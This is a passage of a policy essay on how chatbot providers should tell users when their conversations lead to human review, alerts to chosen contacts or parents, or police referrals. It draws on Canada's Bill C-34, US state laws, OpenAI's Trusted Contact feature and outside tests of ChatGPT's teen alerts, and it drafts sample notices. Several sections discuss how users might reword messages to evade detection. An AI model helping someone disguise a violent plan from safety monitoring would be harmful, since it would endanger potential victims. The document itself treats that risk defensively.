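An operator that broke the law could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever is greater, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). The duty to publish criteria is limited in two ways. Because it covers criteria "if any", an operator that decides case by case could report that it has none. The public version of the plan may also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information that the operator consistently treats as such, so a company that has always kept its detailed review criteria private might argue that it can omit them.

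The operator must also remove all information about the circumstances of police notifications from the public version, whether or not it could prejudice a criminal investigation. Other details about notifications must be removed only if they could do so. The stricter rule for circumstances protects people whom readers might identify and avoids tipping off suspects. It also appears to rule out anonymised examples in the plan, which would show users how reviewers apply a flexible test, though the operator could perhaps publish examples elsewhere. The bill would let accredited researchers obtain some of an operator's data, but not the circumstances of police notifications, so they couldn't use that data to check whether the operator had applied its criteria consistently.

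The plan's rules on police notification cover only harm to "another individual". When the government introduced the bill, Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) announced that chatbots would have to be transparent about their "reporting thresholds" in crises, including when users intend to harm themselves. The bill's text doesn't clearly require this. A suicidal user could read about the operator's measures in the user guidelines, but the operator wouldn't have to publish its criteria for sending the police to her home.

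| Law or bill | Duty to have a protocol | Duty to publish it | Duty to state when someone outside is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm | "Details" on the website | No |
| New York, section 1701 | Suicide and self-harm | None in this section | No |
| Utah, HB 452 | A written policy earns a legal defence | The supplier files the policy with a regulator | No |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Suicide and self-harm | Details and yearly referral count, on the website and in apps | No |
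| Canada, Bill C-34 | Suicide, self-harm and serious harm to others | User guidelines and a safety plan | Police reports about harm to others, if the operator has criteria |

### Canadian guidance on when to notify the police

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information to provide and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person.

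That phrase defines the subject of the guidelines, and the Commission could still choose a narrower test within it. If the Commission only repeated the phrase, the threshold would be low, because the phrase includes neither "imminent" nor "credible", the words OpenAI relied on to explain why it hadn't reported the Tumbler Ridge user. A reviewer could easily suspect a risk in the message about Mark Ellis, and a nervous reviewer might suspect one in the angry remark about the boss.

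The word "should" leaves the decision with the company, since the bill doesn't require chatbot operators to notify the police. Guidelines could still make that decision easier to predict. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the flexible wording in *Grayned* partly because earlier court decisions had narrowed similar words, and a regulator's published examples could also narrow "serious" or "risk". Users would then need to know whether their provider follows the guidelines, which the provider could state in one sentence.

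If Parliament passes the Safe Social Media Act in 2027, the guidelines might not appear until 2028 or later. By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Michael Geist quotes an opposition MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start work and issue guidance.

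### More disclosure or more police reports

Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wants the law to focus on disclosure. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* argues that companies should have to publish their full safety policies, including their standards for escalating a case beyond a flag or a ban, and yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and the police. Geist told MPs in March that nobody should have to meet a company's executives to learn when it reports users (*Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, 2026). Canada's AI minister had needed such a meeting after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

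He opposes a lower threshold for reporting because it could expose harmless users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also expects that such a standard would spread from chatbots to emails, text messages and documents stored online. Under his approach, companies would first disclose their thresholds, and the public could then debate them. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones that better balance safety and privacy.

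Bill C-34 would adopt part of Geist's proposal through the digital safety plan, with the exceptions for missing criteria and confidential information. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes a separate law that would require companies to disclose their safety and escalation policies and to report annually on government and police demands for user data. This reporting requirement is narrower than the totals Geist asked for earlier because it leaves out referrals.

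Other critics object to the bill's vagueness. The Justice Centre (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that unclear duties about harmful content and chatbots will lead companies to censor too much. MediaPolicy.ca reports that free-speech critics make a similar point about hate speech and the bill's large fines. These objections concern removing or blocking speech, but the same reasoning could apply to police reports. A company that isn't sure what the regulator expects may decide that an unnecessary report is safer for it than a missed attack.

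Companies would have more reason to do this if the bill punished them for failing to report. The bill also requires the Commission to consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes guidelines. The government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* goes further, saying that services won't have to do anything that unreasonably limits users' expression. The bill includes that limit in its main duty on harmful content for social media but not in the matching duty for chatbots, though Parliament could add it there. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler (2026) reports that the digital-rights group OpenMedia has asked the committee to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans.

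The 21 US prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December 2026 want more referrals. They included all five New York City district attorneys, and the companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI, AsiaOne reports. The prosecutors asked for firearm safety policies to be in one place and audited for as long as the service runs, and for humans to review high-risk conversations about firearms.

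Geist and the prosecutors disagree about how much companies should report, but both want companies to publish more. These positions are compatible because a company can state a low reporting threshold as clearly as a high one. The requested single page would also help users, who may currently have to compare several documents, as with Anthropic's three different thresholds. However, the prosecutors' letters have no legal force, and a firearm safety policy could list everything the chatbot refuses to explain about guns without including the test for a police report.

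One of the prosecutors' proposals would require a chatbot to switch to a "crisis protocol" when a user shows an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent. The user wouldn't be able to cancel the protocol by calling the conversation role-play. This rule is specific enough for users to check against their own messages. A company that adopted it would have a good reason to announce it, since a novelist who asks how a pistol works and then writes a murderer's threats could trigger it.

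## How to write triggers that inform users without exposing detection methods

None of these laws explains how to write a trigger that people will notice and understand, so a provider could comply with all of them and still leave its users uninformed. The notice also has to omit the detection signals. Researchers have tested some of the available techniques on privacy policies, phone apps and psychiatric care, but not on chatbots.

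### A short notice with a fuller page behind it

A layered notice has a short text that everyone sees and a link to a longer page. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, asked 749 internet users questions about six companies' privacy policies. People answered faster with a layered policy than with an ordinary one, but less accurately, probably because they relied on the short text even when only the full policy contained the answer. None of the formats gave people a reliable understanding of what the companies did.

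A short trigger statement has to include every fact that might change what someone types, for example that staff may read the message or that the police may come. The fuller page can give worked examples, the exact information each recipient gets, and figures on what happens in practice.

A consistent layout also helps. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010) compared standardised tables and short texts with full and layered policies, and its 764 participants found information faster and more accurately with the standardised versions. A provider could likewise write separate entries for human review, chosen contacts, emergency services and the police, each giving the trigger, the recipient and whether the provider tells the user first. Separate entries make it harder to obscure four different thresholds with one phrase. However, they take more space, and readers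 may wrongly assume that only one entry can apply at a time, when a father who plans to kill himself and his children, for example, falls under at least two.

A provider should test whether people understand its notice, because plain words alone don't guarantee that they will. McDonald and colleagues found that people didn't give better answers about policies with better readability scores. Under European guidance on medicine leaflets, the manufacturer asks 20 people to find and explain particular facts, and at least 16 must get each one right. A chatbot provider could show 20 people its notice and the six messages about suicide, violence and abuse, then ask what would happen after each message.

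Such a small test catches bad sentences, but passing it doesn't prove that a notice is good. If only 70% of users understood an entry, it would still pass about one test in four. Volunteers in a quiet room may also understand more than someone reading the same text during a crisis.

### Firm words and borderline examples

Much of the vagueness in existing notices comes from using "may" for everything. A provider can keep "may" for steps that staff decide case by case, and use "will" or "never" for the rest. A "never" needs careful wording, though. "We never contact anyone about past self-harm" could become false if a user mentions both old scars and a plan to hurt themselves tonight, so a provider can instead write "We never contact anyone only because you harmed yourself in the past."

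Examples help most in pairs that differ by one important fact. In the entry on police reports, a provider could write that it would probably report "He ruined my life, and on Saturday I bought a gun" but not "He ruined my life, and on Saturday I bought a car". Another pair could contrast a story about an invented school with hours of role-play about killing real classmates, a case OpenAI's staff disagreed about.

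Readers may treat the reported example as the minimum for reporting, so the provider should add that less could also lead to a report. If its reviewers disagree about an example, the provider can say that the case could go either way.

Examples could reveal detection signals if the provider copied them from the phrases its software looks for. The provider can avoid this by inventing the wording and explaining which fact matters. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI named its detection tools only by type, which reveals little, but it also didn't set out its "structured criteria" for serious cases. Leaving out the criteria is harder to justify, because criteria for human judgment don't have to include phrases or scores.

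An editor could ask whether each doubtful sentence would help an honest user decide what to say, and whether it would help someone disguise a plan they still intend to carry out. The editor should cut any sentence that only helps with disguise. If a sentence does both, the provider has to weigh the two groups of users against each other, and it has more reason to be cautious about violence than about suicide.

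Some facts about detection pass this test easily. OpenAI wrote in the same post that a message can look harmless on its own while a pattern across several conversations suggests danger. Users may assume that each chat is assessed separately, so a notice should say that earlier chats count too. Someone planning an attack could respond by spreading messages over several accounts, but would probably have thought of that anyway.

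### Warning the user before an alert

People remember a notice better if they see it at a relevant moment. *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices* (Balebako, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) compared people who saw a privacy notice in an app store with people who saw it while using a quiz app. Those who saw it during use recalled significantly more. Such messages can also change behaviour. For *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues sent 23 Android users messages about how often their apps collected personal data. Of them, 95% reviewed their settings and 58% restricted them further.

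A timely warning in a chatbot could lead a suicidal user to call her sister or to close the app. Neither experiment can show which is more likely.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which began rolling out on 7 May 2026, combines this kind of warning with a contact the user has chosen. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature is available for personal accounts but not in workplace or school workspaces, and both the user and the contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea.

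OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* explains that the user enters the contact's name and email address, can add a phone number, and ticks a consent box. OpenAI advises her to talk to the contact first and suggests what to say, including what kind of check-in would suit her.

Before reviewers look at a user's case, ChatGPT warns her that her contact may be notified. OpenAI also promises that if she gets no such warning, the conversation won't go to human review and nobody will alert the contact. Few providers tell users this clearly when a particular step is under way.

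Taken literally, however, the promise is too broad. OpenAI also sends conversations to reviewers when its software detects possible violence, and it hasn't promised to warn users in those cases. The promise presumably covers only Trusted Contact reviews, but a user could easily read it as covering every conversation. Adding "for this feature" would fix this.

The warning also reveals something about detection, because a user who wanted to avoid alerts could try different wordings and see which ones trigger it. That is tolerable here because she chose the feature and can remove her contact at any time. A similar warning before a police referral would let someone planning an attack reword his messages until no warning appeared.

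After the warning, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case, with a target of one hour. OpenAI's launch post gives no figure for how often the team meets that target. An hour may be too long for someone who has already taken an overdose, and OpenAI tells users plainly that Trusted Contact isn't an emergency service.

The alert can reach the contact by email, text or WhatsApp, or in ChatGPT. OpenAI publishes a sample, which says that the named user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", asks the contact to reach out, and warns that the system may have misunderstood. Users considering the feature can therefore see what their contact would read. They would learn much less from a phrase like "limited information".

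The threshold remains vague because OpenAI uses "serious safety concern" for both what the software looks for and what the reviewers decide, and doesn't explain whether it requires a plan, an intention or a date. The woman who wishes she hadn't woken up can't tell whether her remark would be enough. The launch post refers to users harming themselves, while the help page refers to suicide. Someone who cuts herself without wanting to die fits the first description but perhaps not the second.

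The main help page also doesn't explain whether a user can stop an alert after the warning, for example by telling the reviewers that she was quoting a song, or what happens if the reviewers think a message to her contact won't be enough. OpenAI could settle much of this in two sentences, such as "We alert your contact if you seem to be planning to end your life. We don't alert them only because you mention passing thoughts of death", if that is its policy.

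### Choices made in advance

Trusted Contact resembles a psychiatric advance directive, in which someone who is well writes down what should happen if they later become too ill to decide. The directive can name treatments and people to call, and describe the signs of a coming crisis.

The evidence that planning ahead reduces coercion is mixed. Henderson, Flood and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, randomly assigned 160 patients either to agree a crisis plan with their clinicians or to receive only usual care. Later, 13% of those offered a plan had compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of the others. A larger trial with 569 patients, *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013), found almost no difference in compulsory admissions (18% and 20%). Its researchers suspected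 that some clinical teams hadn't carried out the planning properly. A chatbot provider that collects preferences but doesn't show them to its reviewers would probably have the same problem.

OpenAI lets users choose who is notified but not what triggers the notification. A provider could also ask whether that person should hear about any talk of suicide or only about a plan, and whether the user has had a bad experience with the police. The provider would then have to guess less about what the user wants, without revealing how its software works.

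Advance choices can go out of date, however. A user may come to fear the sister she named as her contact months earlier. To correct a contact's details in ChatGPT, the user has to remove the contact and send a new invitation, which the contact has a week to accept, so she may have no contact in the meantime. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that a contact's withdrawal through customer support can also take up to a week. A provider should tell users whenever they have no active contact. Users also can't choose in advance to keep the police from being told about a threat to somebody else.

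### Dated changes and outside tests

Users can rely on a trigger statement only if they know which version applies. Labels such as "Updated: 1 hour ago" on OpenAI's help pages don't show readers what changed or whether it matters. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* listed the user's name and email address as part of the contact's invitation. The August version differed slightly, with the name and "email address or phone number". OpenAI's policy for law-enforcement requests, by contrast, has a version number, v2025.12.

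A useful change record would show the old and new sentences, the date, and whether the provider had changed its practice or only its description. It would take little work to keep, and it would have shown whether OpenAI meant to lower its threshold when it replaced "threat" with "risk" in its test for police referrals. Someone would still have to compare the current text with practice to check that staff follow it.

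Outsiders have tested what triggers ChatGPT's alerts to parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. Broader testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). The institute suspects that alerts depend more on a teenager's accumulated history than on how serious a message is.

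OpenAI rejects the findings and told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). IPM adds that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for three hours, and that some, but not all, of the test accounts were still within that period. OpenAI also said a technical issue may have delayed messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

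Even if OpenAI is right, parents needed to know about the three-hour wait, and telling them would do little to help a teenager evade detection. If the institute is right about account history, a parent could be wrongly reassured by hearing nothing after a first terrible message.

The institute used a more careful method to test whether ChatGPT's replies directed teenagers to help. Engadget reports that three child psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts and judged that 201 called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the teen version launched and 23% afterwards. An auditor could similarly ask a panel which past cases met a provider's published criterion, then compare the panel's answers with what the staff did.

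That kind of audit requires access to the provider's records. Testers can pretend to be suicidal teenagers, but they can't responsibly report an invented gunman to the police, and test accounts reveal little about how often false alarms affect real users. However, giving auditors access would mean more strangers reading private conversations. The auditor's independence also matters. The institute controls its own findings but gets some of its funding from industry, and Engadget notes that the OpenAI Foundation is one of its funders.

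### Figures for the Community Safety Report

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, would be an obvious place to publish such checks. According to Rijo, it will cover July to December 2026 and explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but hasn't specified which measures it will include. Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing how many accounts it bans, how many chats ChatGPT ends automatically, or how often its system for estimating users' ages is wrong.

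OpenAI already publishes comparable counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation between January and June 2026. Its table of government requests for the second half of 2025 has a layout worth copying because readers can see how often a request succeeds. The table lists 75 requests for the content of conversations alongside the 62 that led to disclosure and the 84 accounts involved.

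For trigger statements, a useful report would follow conversations through each step:

| Step | Figures to publish | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Conversations and users flagged, by subject | How often software picks someone out |
| Human review | Number read; typical and longest waits | Whether reviewers meet the one-hour target |
| Contacts | Alerts to parents and to chosen contacts, listed separately | How many reviews lead to a message |
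| Police | Referrals by country and kind of danger | Whether practice fits the published test |
| False alarms | Alerts and referrals that staff later judged mistaken | How often jokes, fiction or misreadings have consequences |
| Missed cases | Serious cases in a random sample of unflagged conversations | How much the software overlooks |

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without figures for the earlier steps. If reviewers read 4,000 conversations about violence in a quarter and referred 200 to the police, they referred one in 20. If they read 400,000 and referred the same number, the share would be one in 2,000, and a user whose angry joke caught a reviewer's attention would have much less to worry about.

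Providers that report false alarms need to define them, because a suicidal user who survives after an alert may have been in no danger or may have been saved by the alert. A provider could count an alert as false only when later information shows that the user never met the criterion, for example because she was writing a novel. This would miss some errors, but readers could compare one period with the next. These totals would do little to help someone evade detection, although a provider may need to combine very small numbers so that nobody can identify the people involved.

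### A model notice

The following notice is for an imagined support app for adults, and it is a little over 200 words long:

> This notice (version 3, 1 December 2026) explains who may see what you write. Software picks out conversations that may involve suicide, self-harm, violence or abuse, and our staff may read them, even if you were joking or describing the past. If staff think you are planning to end your life, we will tell you, then ask your chosen contact to check on you. We won't share your messages with them. If staff think you will try to end your life within a day, or have already started, we will tell you, then call an ambulance if we know where you are. Police may come too. If staff see a real danger that you will kill or seriously injure someone, we will report it to the police, perhaps without telling you. We may do this even if you haven't made a threat. For example, blaming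 someone by name and buying a gun could be enough. If you say someone is hurting a child, we will tell you, then report it to child protection. We never contact anyone only because you are angry, wish you were dead, once harmed yourself or were abused as a child. Staff must judge how serious a danger is and how soon it may happen, and they can be wrong. Courts can also demand your messages. Our safety page has examples, figures and past versions of this notice.

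The table applies the notice to the six messages.

| Message | What the user can predict | What staff still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wish not to wake up | Staff may read it; no outside contact | Whether other messages point to a plan |
| Past self-harm | Staff may read it; no outside contact | Whether it has started again |
| Suicide plan for tonight | User told; contact alerted, if there is one; ambulance if location known, perhaps police | Whether the user means it |
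| Angry remark about boss | Staff may read it; no outside contact | Whether it is only anger |
| Named target and new gun | Police report likely, perhaps without warning | Whether the danger is real |
| Child being hit | User told; child protection report | Whether it is still happening |

Most of the entries describe what staff believe rather than what the user has typed, so avoiding a particular phrase doesn't guarantee that staff won't act. The sentence beginning "We never" gives more certainty to people in no immediate danger. The words "were abused as a child" are there for adults like the woman who is angry with her brother.

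Stating the time limit for sending an ambulance could still help someone avoid one. A man who plans to die tonight might write "next week" instead. If he has chosen a contact, staff would still alert that person, because the trigger for alerting contacts has no time limit. If he hasn't, the provider may lose its chance to send help, and no wording can entirely prevent that.

"A real danger" is the vaguest phrase in the notice. The gun example narrows it, and in the last paragraph the provider admits that staff have to use their judgment. A user whose dark joke might be misread has good reason to want the sentence "They can be wrong", even if the provider is tempted to delete it.

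### Changes for teenagers and for services without reviewers

A version for teenagers needs an entry for parents in place of the chosen contact:

> We will alert the parent whose account is linked to yours if staff think you are planning to end your life, have recently harmed yourself or may seriously hurt someone. We will usually tell you first, and we won't share your messages. We won't alert your parent just because you are sad, stressed or angry. If you aren't safe with that parent, tell us, and we will look for another adult who can help. Alerts can be late or fail, so if you need help now, call a crisis line.

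The provider would also have to change the rest of the notice. A promise not to contact anyone "only because you were abused as a child" could silence a 15-year-old who is still being abused. The child protection entry should begin "If you tell us that someone is hurting you or another child", and staff should not alert a parent whom the teenager has accused. If the provider can suspend an account over violent conversations and tell the parents, as OpenAI plans to do, the notice should say so.

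Parents need a companion notice that states any delay after linking accounts and the usual time before an alert. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is notified, and the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. The notice should include any such target, preferably next to the share of alerts that meet it.

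A service with no human reviewers can't promise that anyone will weigh the context. If its software called the police by itself, the man who was annoyed with his boss might find officers at his door. The safest policy for such a service is probably to leave outside contact to the user, and its notice could be much shorter:

> No person is watching this conversation. If our software detects that you may be planning to end your life, it will show you a crisis line and offer to message your chosen contact. It will send the message only if you agree. We never call an ambulance or the police. The software misses some people in danger and reacts to some jokes.

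Under this policy, the man with a plan for tonight would probably see a crisis line, and nobody would come unless he asked for help. The other five messages would lead to no outside contact, even the one about Mark Ellis and the gun. Users could learn by trial and error what triggers the software, but they'd gain little, since it can't contact anyone without their agreement. The greater danger is that someone will think a sympathetic reply means a person has read her message and is sending help, so the first sentence of the notice should stay visible during the conversation.
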